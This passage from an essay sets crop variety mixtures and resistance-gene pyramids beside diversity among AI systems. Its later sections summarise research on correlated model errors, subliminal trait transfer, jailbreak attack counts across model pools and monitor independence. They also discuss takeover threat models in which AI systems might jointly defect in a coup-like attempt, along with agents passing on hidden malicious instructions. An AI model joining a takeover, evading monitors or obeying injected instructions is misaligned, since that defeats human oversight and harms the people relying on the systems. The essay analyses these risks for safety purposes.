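The best-known field test took place in the Chinese province of Yunnan, where blast badly damages the valued glutinous (sticky) rice varieties. In 1997 Zhu Youyong of Yunnan Agricultural University and colleagues planted different varieties in adjacent small fields, but the disease was still severe in the susceptible varieties. Farmers elsewhere in the same county changed the design, planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of a more resistant hybrid, as some local farmers had done since about 1983. This worked so well that the researchers adopted it, as they recount in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001).

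Five townships planted all 812 hectares of their rice land with such mixtures in 1998, and ten townships planted 3,342 hectares in 1999. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one for the mixture and one for each variety alone. Blast on the glutinous rice was on average 94% less severe in the mixture than in the plots where it grew alone. On the hybrids, blast was 1 to 25% less severe in the mixture in 1998 and 59% less severe on average in 1999, when farmers sprayed no fungicide on the leaves or panicles.

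The mixed plots yielded about 830 to 920 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrid alone. Part of that gain is unrelated to disease, because the farmers kept the usual number of hybrid rows and added the glutinous rows between them. The glutinous rice yielded 89% more than when grown alone, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute.

Dilution may not be the only reason the disease declined. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) reports that the glutinous plants were 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrids, so their grain heads may have stayed drier above the shorter rows. If so, mixing two varieties of equal height might work less well. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes that some of the other combinations the researchers identified did not control blast. Still,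 this is unusually good evidence, because the mixtures covered whole townships and few spores came in from uniform fields nearby.

### Barley in East Germany and weaker results elsewhere

East Germany tried mixtures on a much larger scale. In the early 1980s about half of its barley fields had severe powdery mildew. By 1990 farmers had sown 92% of the barley land, or 360,000 hectares, with mixtures. The share of severely infected fields had fallen to 10%, and the share sprayed with fungicide had fallen by about two-thirds. This was not a randomised trial, so something else could have contributed, but neighbouring countries without mixtures saw no similar decline.

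Mildew types that could attack more than one variety became more common in East Germany during those years. They also became more common in Czechoslovakia, where farmers did not grow mixtures, so spores blowing in from elsewhere may explain the change. *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley* (Wolfe, 1991) reports a long-term experiment with four barley varieties in which mixtures kept their yield advantage even as such types became more frequent.

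Success on this scale is unusual. In the collection that Mew and colleagues edited, the Japanese plant pathologist S. Koizumi pools about 40 trials of rice mixtures. On average the mixtures reduced leaf blast by 52% and blast on the grain heads by 26%, and raised yields by 9.2%. One mixture had 97% less leaf blast than its components grown separately, and another had 51% more. Many of these trials used small plots during heavy natural epidemics, when spores drifting from neighboring susceptible plots would have hidden some of the benefit.

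Mixtures reduce other diseases less. For eyespot, a soil-borne disease of wheat, the largest reduction in three published studies was 13%, and the other results were too small to distinguish from chance. Mixtures of varieties with partial resistance have sometimes reduced a disease in one year and increased it in the next. Even for powdery mildew, which is well suited to control by mixtures, an earlier review found reductions ranging from 4% to 89%. Mundt warns that researchers are less likely to publish failures, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one.

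Pathogens can quickly overcome all the resistances in a small mixture. In 1995 Japan's Miyagi Prefecture released a mixture of three lines of the popular rice Sasanishiki, each with a different resistance gene. A year later researchers found a blast race that could attack all three. Breeders added a fourth line in 1997, and by 1998 researchers had found a race that could attack that one as well. The mixture still suffered little damage, since those races were rare, the weather did not favour blast and farmers sprayed once a season. Because pathogens can adapt in this way, ReMIX's *Designing mixtures to suppress airborne pathogens* advises farmers to change the resistances in a mixture over time.

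### Mixtures, mosaics, rotation and pyramids

Farmers with two resistance genes can use them in a mixture, a mosaic (a different variety in each field) or a rotation (a different variety each season). Breeders can instead put both genes into one variety. This is called pyramiding, and it is the closest counterpart in crops to layering AI safety methods.

A resistance gene will probably stay effective longer in a mixture than on its own over the same area, because less of the crop carries it. It is harder to say which arrangement gives the most years of resistance from a fixed set of genes. *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with 180,000 computer simulations of a rust fungus. Each simulation covered 48 years in a landscape of about 150 fields, some planted with a susceptible variety and the rest with two resistance genes in one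 of the four arrangements.

The ranking depended on how easily the fungus mutated. When the chance that a spore would mutate to overcome a given gene was one in ten million, the pyramid never failed, while mixtures, mosaics and rotations sometimes lost one or both genes. At one in ten thousand, those three nearly always lost both genes within a season, while the pyramid lasted all 48 years in 30% of runs.

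Pyramids did worse on another measure, the emergence of a "superpathogen" able to defeat both genes. The table gives the share of runs in which one became established when mutations were frequent but each reduced the fungus's ability to infect susceptible plants by 75%.

| Strategy | Where the two genes are | Runs with a superpathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | In different plants in one field | 9% |
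| Mosaic | In different fields | 11% |
| Rotation | In the same field in different seasons | 41% |
| Pyramid | In the same plant | 49% |

A likely reason is that a fungus with one mutation can already live on part of a mixture or mosaic, so it gains less from a second. In a pyramid, only a fungus with both mutations can infect the resistant plants. But the advantage of mixtures in the table depends on the mutations reducing the fungus's fitness. When they didn't, a superpathogen emerged in almost every run with frequent mutations, whatever the arrangement. Mundt considers the evidence for such reductions very weak, because pathogens that lose fitness at first tend to evolve ways to compensate. These runs are therefore a poor reason to prefer mixtures to pyramids.

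Field evidence is scarce. Rimbaud and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had compared several of the strategies, reported in *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*. It tested them against root-knot nematodes, microscopic worms that attack roots. Over three years, the resistance genes in pepper and lettuce lasted longer in pyramids than in mixtures or rotations, according to *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*. This supports pyramids, but three years is short, and worms in the soil spread far more slowly than spores on the wind. The models do not all agree. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* cites one in which mosaics of resistant and susceptible fields did at least as well as pyramids.

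### Defeating a pyramid one gene at a time

A pyramid is strong because a pathogen needs several rare mutations at once to overcome it. Suppose one spore in ten million (10⁻⁷) can overcome a given gene, and the crop in a region releases 10¹² spores in a season. About 100,000 spores can then attack a variety with that gene alone. If the mutations are independent, only one spore in 10¹⁴ can overcome two genes, and one would appear about once in a hundred seasons.

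This protection disappears if farmers nearby grow varieties that each have only one of the genes. A spore that defeats the first gene can multiply on the variety that has only that gene. Its descendants need only one more mutation to attack the pyramid, and once they release 10¹² spores a season, about 100,000 of those spores will have it. Rimbaud and colleagues did not simulate this danger, because they never modelled single-gene varieties growing beside a pyramid.

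*Unanticipated benefits and potential ecological costs associated with pyramiding leafhopper resistance loci* cites selection experiments in which rice with two resistance genes stayed resistant to green leafhoppers longer than rice with one. But it also reports that the two-gene rice was less resistant to leafhoppers already adapted to the single-gene lines.

Wheat breeders have given stem rust similar opportunities. The race Ug99, first detected in Uganda in 1998–99, could attack wheat that depended on a widely planted gene called *Sr31*. Breeders replaced it with two other genes, but variants of Ug99 overcame those too, as Kwiatek, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) recount in *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)*. Researchers have since put five resistance genes into wheat as a single block. The plants did very well in field trials, but the researchers found a strain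 of the fungus that could overcome several of the five genes. A pyramid is therefore weaker than its number of genes suggests if the pathogen has already overcome some of them elsewhere.

Pyramids can still last. The National Research Council reported in 1993 that certain combinations of genes had protected wheat from stem rust for longer, and that the United States had had no widespread epidemic of it since the late 1950s. Kwiatek and colleagues recommend not growing varieties that carry only one of a pyramid's genes in the same region, and monitoring which genes the local races of the pathogen can already overcome. The first precaution requires cooperation, because one company can ruin another's pyramid by selling a variety with only one of its genes.

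The evidence favours pyramids for making resistance last where that cooperation is possible. Where it is not, a mixture is safer, because if a race defeats one variety, the others can still resist it. A single pyramid planted everywhere is a uniform crop, so a race that defeats it threatens the whole crop. Farmers could reduce that risk by mixing varieties with different pyramids, if breeders had enough useful genes to make them.

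### Why most fields still have one variety

By about 2000, farmers sowed mixtures on 13% of the winter wheat land in Oregon and 18% of the land growing the main type of winter wheat in Washington state. But single-variety fields are still the usual practice, partly because a uniform crop is convenient, as *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies* explains.

How much this matters depends on the crop. Shoppers buy apples by variety, so a grower with a mixed orchard has to pick or sort each variety separately. Wheat buyers often do not separate varieties, and flour and malt from mixtures have generally been at least as good as the average of the varieties in them. Combine harvesters can handle some difference in height, but varieties that ripen at different times cause problems where summers are wet. In Yunnan, farmers harvested by hand and could easily keep the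 two kinds of rice apart. Mundt thinks people have often exaggerated these practical difficulties, and the experience of the American wheat farmers supports this for at least one mechanised crop.

Seed is a further expense, because somebody has to grow the varieties separately, blend them and check that they still resist different local races. Farmers can blend seed themselves, but few can check the resistances without help from a plant pathologist.

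Mixtures bring only a modest financial gain in an ordinary year. When there is little disease, they often yield 1 to 5% more than the average of their components, but a farmer would compare them with the best single variety available. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* (Creissen, Jorgensen and Brown, 2016) found that three-way mixtures roughly matched the best single varieties and had steadier yields. Mixtures therefore make more sense for a farmer who cannot afford a bad year than for one who is confident of picking the best variety.

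Farmers also have little reason to consider that a mixed field sends fewer spores to neighbouring farms, because nobody pays them for it. An early adopter surrounded by uniform fields still receives many spores and may conclude that mixtures do not work. If the whole district adopts them, every farm receives fewer spores and each mixture works better. The National Research Council observed that farmers also rely on breeders to replace a variety that fails.

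In Yunnan, public officials helped farmers act together. They first won over county governments, then trained about 400 technicians and more than 7,000 farmers in 2000 alone. They also showed video clips during commercial breaks in popular television programmes. Estimates of the area planted with mixtures that year range from 25,000 to 42,500 hectares, and by 2001 the area had reached about 100,000 hectares.

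## Evidence that AI systems fail together

Models from rival AI companies might fail in different ways, like the plants in a good variety mixture, or they might share a weakness, like the corn hybrids of 1970, which had different names but the same Texas cytoplasm. Researchers have investigated this by tracing what the models have in common, and by giving many models the same tasks and counting how often they fail together.

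### Tracing what models share

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists the components that AI systems can share when they write, defend and attack software, and proposes a test for each. Four of them apply to language models in general:

| Shared component | What sharing it can cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what is normal, and exposure to the same tampered text | Ask developers to disclose how far their data overlap |
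| Lineage (the same base model, architecture or teacher) | Nearly identical errors, and attacks that work on several models | Count shared mistakes on a set of problems with known flaws |
| Post-training and safety tests | Similar habits of refusal, and a bias towards a model's own answers when it judges them | Have models judge answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Tools and instructions | The same configuration flaw in every system | Audit the configurations |

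Buying models from two companies mainly changes the post-training row, since both may have trained on the same public text.

Outsiders can rarely list the training data, architectures and teacher models behind the leading AI models, and in 2026 even researchers who studied the question had to guess. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, presumed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used partly different training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* describes OpenAI's own models as "likely" to share architectures and training. Teacher models are easier to trace when a developer announces them, as DeepSeek did with the models it distilled from R1. But volunteers have also trained open models on outputs that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could describe only as "attributed to" Claude. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how models behave.

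### The same wrong answers

The simplest approach is to look at multiple-choice questions that two models both get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option. If both chose at random among the wrong options, they would match a third of the time on a question with four options. Models from different leading companies matched more often than random choice would predict.

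In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models' mistakes using a measure that adjusts for each model's accuracy. They found that the mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They saw this as a problem for oversight because developers increasingly use one model to check another.

Both results are weaker evidence than they appear. Models, like people, are more likely to choose a wrong option that reflects a common misconception, so two models can choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time without any special connection. The trend with capability could also have a cause other than shared weaknesses. A very good model misses mainly the hardest questions and those with a mistake in the answer key, so two very good models would share "errors" partly because both gave the correct answer and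 were marked wrong.

In a forecasting study, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the known outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and noted that correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3.

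But these correlations are nearly worthless without a baseline, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half the questions turn out "yes", and two forecasters each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random without reading the question. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12. The two errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 1/4, and each error has a variance of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The correlation between their errors is therefore (1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 0.75, as high as the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's.

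Real forecasters do not guess at random, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them either. A fairer test would remove the effect of the shared outcome by calculating the correlation separately for questions that came out "yes" and "no". All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro also found that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned the bias from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to be sure.

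### How much agreement to expect

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* addresses the general problem of choosing a baseline. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. But if 80% of the questions are easy for any model and the rest are too hard for any model, the two will be right and wrong on exactly the same questions, even if they have nothing in common except the test.

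The researchers applied this idea to two sets of test results like those Kim and colleagues had used, one covering 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This is not conclusive, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the pool shares a weakness, the questions it affects look hard, and the shared failures don't count as excess agreement. When the researchers compared OpenAI's models only with each other, they found almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the measured excess agreement among the OpenAI models rose. They got the same result with simpler models that predict people's incomes. Worf's paired trial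 of corn likewise needed plants with normal cytoplasm to reveal the weakness of the Texas type.

The paper also proves that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore need a reason for their choice of baseline other than how well it fits the data. In the larger set of results, the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to skill in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some of the similarity was real and remained after correcting for difficulty, but that earlier estimates of its size were probably too high.

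In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would share errors. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how similar the text was by compressing it. If two answers compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they have a lot of structure in common. They then corrected for character frequency by repeating the measurement on scrambled text.

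They compared these similarities with the models' errors on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how attractive the wrong answers to each question were. On their scale, 0 means a pair shares no more errors than chance predicts and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar text averaged 0.167 and those with the least similar text averaged 0.086. The average was nearly the same for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and those whose answers were furthest apart.

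The effect was consistent but small. After the researchers controlled for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in text and shared error averaged −0.216, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation. Without the correction for character frequencies, the correlation reversed, and models that looked more different shared slightly more errors. A buyer could easily pick two models whose differences don't protect against shared errors. The study also can't detect a flaw common to all 38 models, because its baseline comes from the same pool.

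### Programs that people and AI agents wrote separately

Software engineers faced the question of whether systems fail together long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works well if the teams make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. When Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometry.

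Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in theory a year earlier why this could happen. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and one input in ten is hard. Each program fails on 5.9% of all inputs, so independence predicts that both will fail on 0.35%. In fact both fail on 2.5%, seven times as many, even if the programmers have never met. Ghanem applies the same reasoning to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. If *b* is the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task and *t* is the chance that the checker misses it, the share of tasks on which a mistake gets through is

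average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the writer are also hard for the checker. Training both on the same material is likely to increase it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write and revise programs by themselves. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

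This understates the problem, because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for much of the predicted figure. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently. The programs in each of the other two languages also had 419. Most of these failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

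Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. The researchers call this strong evidence that the method is useful. But if the failures had been independent, an average group of three would have failed on fewer than one input. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, since the other 47 failed on only about 173 inputs on average. The results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on nearly the same 419 inputs, so voting couldn't correct most of those failures when at least two of the three programs were among the 18.

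*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 smaller problems, so its result does not depend on a single specification. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, implying a score of about 95% in that case. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

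These experiments are better evidence than the multiple-choice tests because the researchers could read the programs and find the common mistake. But they do not show that shared training caused the mistake. Students in 1986 also got the geometry wrong, and the only training they shared was their textbooks and courses. Some of the correlation in errors would therefore probably remain no matter how differently developers trained their models.

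### Why the developer's name is a poor guide

Among pairs of programs in Ron and colleagues' results where both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs written by the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs written by different agent systems, 87 of 158 (55%) did. Switching to another company's agent therefore helped, but more than half of those pairs still had identical failures.

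Tieman and Markou call the developer's name a weak proxy for independence. They base this on earlier work by Kim, Goel and their colleagues, and did not themselves compare pairs of models from the same developer with pairs from different developers. The name does carry some information, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* reports groups of related models, and Nogueira and colleagues found that mixed groups of models did better than copies of one. But anyone who counts developers will overestimate diversity, much as the tallies of crop varieties did. Ghanem predicts that measured overlap in data, lineage and post-training would be a better guide than the vendor's name. Until someone tests that prediction, anyone who wants one model to check another would be safest measuring how often those two fail together.

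### Traits that pass between related models

Models can resemble each other because they work on the same hard problems, but they can also inherit traits from one another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an unexpected form of this inheritance in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they made a model prefer owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy began to prefer owls too. Undesirable traits could also pass through unrelated data. The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it came from different base models.

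A short calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student are related. A model's behaviour depends on its internal numbers. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose internal numbers differ by a small change *d*. On any set of prompts, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each internal number. If the student takes a small training step towards those outputs, its numbers move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative because it is a square. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for particular birds. In an unrelated model, the same internal numbers have different effects, so the argument doesn't hold.

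Subliminal learning resembles Texas cytoplasm in that an unwanted trait accompanies a wanted one, and inspecting what is visible does not reveal it. But breeders could put Texas cytoplasm into almost any inbred line, while subliminal learning seems to need a teacher model and a student model with a common origin. The base model is a closer match for the cytoplasm, since every developer who builds on the same open model inherits its hidden traits, however different the post-training. Subliminal learning adds a way for new traits to spread among models built on the same base. It is much less of a threat to companies that each train their own base model from scratch.

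Models also learn from each other's outputs less directly, when text they wrote ends up on the web and in later training data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this by dividing a fixed set of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retraining them ten times on their pooled outputs. The single model did best for the first few rounds, but the group of four did best over all ten. The models were tiny by current standards, and the test measured how well they predicted text, not how safe they were. Still, the results suggest that a single model can look like the best choice for some time before its disadvantages appear.

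### How many attacks it takes to break a whole pool

For safety, it matters most whether models share weaknesses that an attacker can use. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured this by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a pool, where breaking a model means getting it to answer a harmful request. For a pool of eight models, the count ranges from one, if a single attack works on all of them, to eight, if each model needs its own. A mixture of four crop varieties, each susceptible to a different race of a pathogen, would have a count of four.

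The researchers compared pools of open models before and after training on the outputs of shared teachers, first DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks over 100 harmful requests.

| Pool | Original models | After training on R1 outputs | After further training on Opus outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
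| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

In the larger pool, an attacker needed about 29% fewer attacks after both rounds of training. The models still did not all share one weakness, because breaking all eight took nearly four attacks on average. The smaller pool came much closer to having a single shared weakness, but its original models had no safety training, so it is a poor guide to products that have it.

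The number of attacks needed to break most of a pool of models can fall for two reasons. The models may have acquired the same weakness from their shared teacher, or each may have become easier to break, so that each attack works on more of them. Both seem to have happened. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%. The researchers did not train a comparison pool in which each model had a different teacher, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from sharing a teacher and how much from additional training of any kind.

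In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained twenty varied programs for reading handwritten digits on labels from a single teacher. Individually, the programs hardly became easier to fool, but it took fewer attacks to fool most of them. This supports the idea that a shared teacher can make programs' weaknesses more similar, at least in small image classifiers.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the language model result, because most of the students came from different base models than their teachers. The students more likely picked up shared habits from the visible text, such as the way R1 reasons through a request before answering it. If so, developers may be able to find the cause by studying the training data. The counts are estimates, because the search may miss a smaller set of attacks that would break the pool, or fail to break a model that a better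 attack would break.

### From wrong answers to unsafe behaviour

Most of these studies measured mistakes on questions with a right answer. Such mistakes are weak evidence about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. A model usually gets a chemistry question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, whereas it may deceive a user knowingly. Two models could share knowledge gaps because they were trained on the same web pages, yet behave differently when they have a chance to cheat. They could also have different gaps but the same tendency to cheat, if their developers rewarded them in similar ways.

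The attack counts are more relevant, because they concern refusals that developers deliberately trained. But they measure how well models resist outsiders, and a model that resists every outsider can still misbehave on its own initiative. They don't show whether the methods developers use to prevent such misbehavior share failure modes.

Ghanem's proposed measure would allow a more direct test. It divides the rate at which a checker misses faults made by the system it oversees by the rate at which it misses faults from an independent source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. A monitor that misses 60% of the faults from a model in its own family and 20% of the independent faults has a ratio of 3. To use this measure for alignment, researchers would need realistic examples of misbehaviour by models from several developers. The examples would have to include unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour,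 because a monitor could pass a test that contains only familiar kinds, just as Texas cytoplasm passed Hooker's test with the wrong race of the fungus.

Detecting rare joint failures requires large tests. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous act in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same act about once in 10,000 cases. A test with 1,000 cases would then produce 0.1 joint misses on average. If the safeguards share all their weaknesses, the same test would produce about ten, which could easily expose the problem. But if joint misses were ten times as common as independence predicts, the test would produce only one on average, and more than a third of the time it would produce none.

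## Where crops and AI systems differ

Whether diversity makes AI systems safer depends both on how often they fail together and on how much harm each additional failure does. AI can differ sharply from crops in the second respect.

### How losses combine

Suppose a country plants a single corn variety, and each year there is a 1% chance that disease destroys it. The country loses everything about once a century, which averages out at 1% of its corn a year. Now suppose it divides the land equally among ten varieties, each with its own independent 1% risk. The average loss is still 1%, because crop losses add up. But the country loses exactly a tenth of its corn in about 9% of years, a fifth or more in about 0.4%, and practically never all of it. Diversity has left the average loss unchanged and removed the worst year. That is worth a lot, because a country can replace a tenth of its corn from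 stores and imports far more easily than all of it. (In a real field, diversity can also lower the average, because resistant plants slow the spread of disease.)

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance of releasing a system that fails dangerously. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰. If the failures are perfectly correlated, both chances are 1%. The table also includes a case in which a flaw common to all ten systems accounts for a tenth of each developer's risk and the rest is independent.

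| How the failures are related | At least one fails | At least two fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.43% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| A tenth of each developer's risk is common | 8.7% | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| Perfectly correlated | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If one failed AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe, having ten developers use different methods raises the risk, because it creates ten separate chances of failure instead of one. But if any sound system can contain the others, a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, and using different methods makes that almost impossible.

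The truth may lie between these extremes. If sound systems can contain one failed system but not two, the chance of catastrophe is 0.43% when failures are independent and 1% when they are perfectly correlated. Independence is safer here only because each system is unlikely to fail. If each developer had a 20% chance of failure, two or more independent failures would occur 62% of the time, compared with 20% under perfect correlation. Diversity would then reduce the danger only if a catastrophe took at least four failures, since four or more independent failures would occur 12% of the time.

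A small flaw common to all the systems barely changes the chance that at least one fails, but it accounts for nearly all of the chance that they all fail. In the table, it raises the chance that all fail from one in 10²⁰ to one in a thousand. Adding an eleventh developer whose system had the same flaw would not lower that chance, and would slightly raise the chance that at least one system fails. Halving the risk from the common flaw would halve the chance that all fail.

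These calculations assume that each developer's own risk stays at 1%, but copying other developers' methods could change that risk. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, it may be safest for everyone to adopt the best-tested method, even though that makes their systems more alike.

### When one failure is enough

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one chatbot to provide them and can try ten in an afternoon, so each developer with different safeguards gives that person another chance. But if an AI system tries to seize power, other AI systems may obstruct it.

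In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world where AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thinks one system behaving badly would generally not be a problem, because the others would oppose it, report it or let people correct it. He worries instead that all the most capable systems could have the same fault.

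Even then, the systems might behave well for a long time. While a takeover is impossible, people would correct any system that attempted one. Once the systems could succeed together, each might benefit from joining an attempt, but only if enough others joined too. Christiano compares this to a coup. If a war or some other shock weakened human control, a few systems could defect, and their defection could persuade others that the attempt would succeed.

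Corn has no equivalent of this, because a plant's susceptibility does not depend on expectations about other plants. Since AI systems may act on what they expect other systems to do, tests in ordinary conditions could underestimate how often they would fail together in a crisis. Systems with different faults might also fail simultaneously in response to the same opportunity. Training them separately would make a common fault less likely, but would not ensure that some of them stayed loyal. Christiano calls these conclusions speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

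### Whether AI systems would be aligned or misaligned together

Containment requires some systems to be sound when others are not. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that this is unlikely because advanced AI systems will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. His reasons were mainly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies and adapt them to new tasks. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. A government that insists on training its own system will probably repeat the method that already worked rather than risk a failed training run.

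Hubinger also expected the similarity to last, because developers would use the first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to inherit their alignment, good or bad. He thought smaller and more reckless groups would eventually be able to afford systems like the first ones, but that the leading systems would be far ahead by then.

If Hubinger is right, people with aligned AI will rarely have to fight or bargain with misaligned AI, because the two will not exist at the same time. But the outcome will then depend on the first advanced system. This is the bottom row of the table, where everyone shares a single chance of failure and no sound systems are left to help if that failure happens.

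The most substantial reply came from a critic who expected developers to use similar algorithms but different data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The critic thought alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, and that anyone who calls AI systems alike should say in what respect. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mainly directs it to a task and does not change its ultimate goal. The critic also expected most systems to end up equally aligned, but attributed this to people working to make all of them safe.

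Others asked whether a competitor might copy what makes a system capable and skimp on what makes it safe. Hubinger thought copying the safety method too would be easiest and least risky. Competitors have sometimes settled on similar designs. Nearly all fighter aircraft of the Second World War, for example, were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. But the Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs at once because its scientists were not sure which would work better.

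Experiments on neural networks give Hubinger some support. When a network is already much larger than it needs to be to fit its data, making it larger still tends to reduce how much its predictions vary between training runs. But these experiments compared predictions on ordinary test data, and two models could agree on nearly all of it while pursuing different goals.

Hubinger's economic premises have held up only in part. Several companies have trained their own leading models instead of licensing one, though they have used much the same methods. Their safeguards also seem to differ, since breaking open models from five developers took several different attacks. For now, the critic's view that AI systems have similar algorithms but partly different behaviour seems closer to the facts. Hubinger's view could become more accurate if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors.

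### How a failure reaches every system

The corn blight took about six months to spread from Florida to Minnesota. A flaw in an AI model does not have to spread, because every copy has it from the start. Someone who finds an attack that works on one copy can publish it, and within minutes others can use it against every copy. The closest agricultural equivalent is the spread of the Gros Michel banana, because the suckers that planters used to grow it also carried its disease.

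This removes one of the main benefits of a variety mixture, in which resistant plants also protect their susceptible neighbours. If half a country's hospitals use one AI model and half use another, an attacker who can defeat the first model can still reach every hospital that uses it. Using two models limits the damage to half the hospitals but doesn't protect the hospitals in that half.

Mixing different AI systems would help more against an attack that spreads from one system to another than against one that reaches each system directly. For example, an AI agent might receive a message with hidden malicious instructions, obey them and send them to other agents. Agents that ignore the instructions would interrupt the spread, much as resistant plants do. How far the mathematics of plant disease applies to AI depends on which kind of attack is involved.

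### What exposes the weakness

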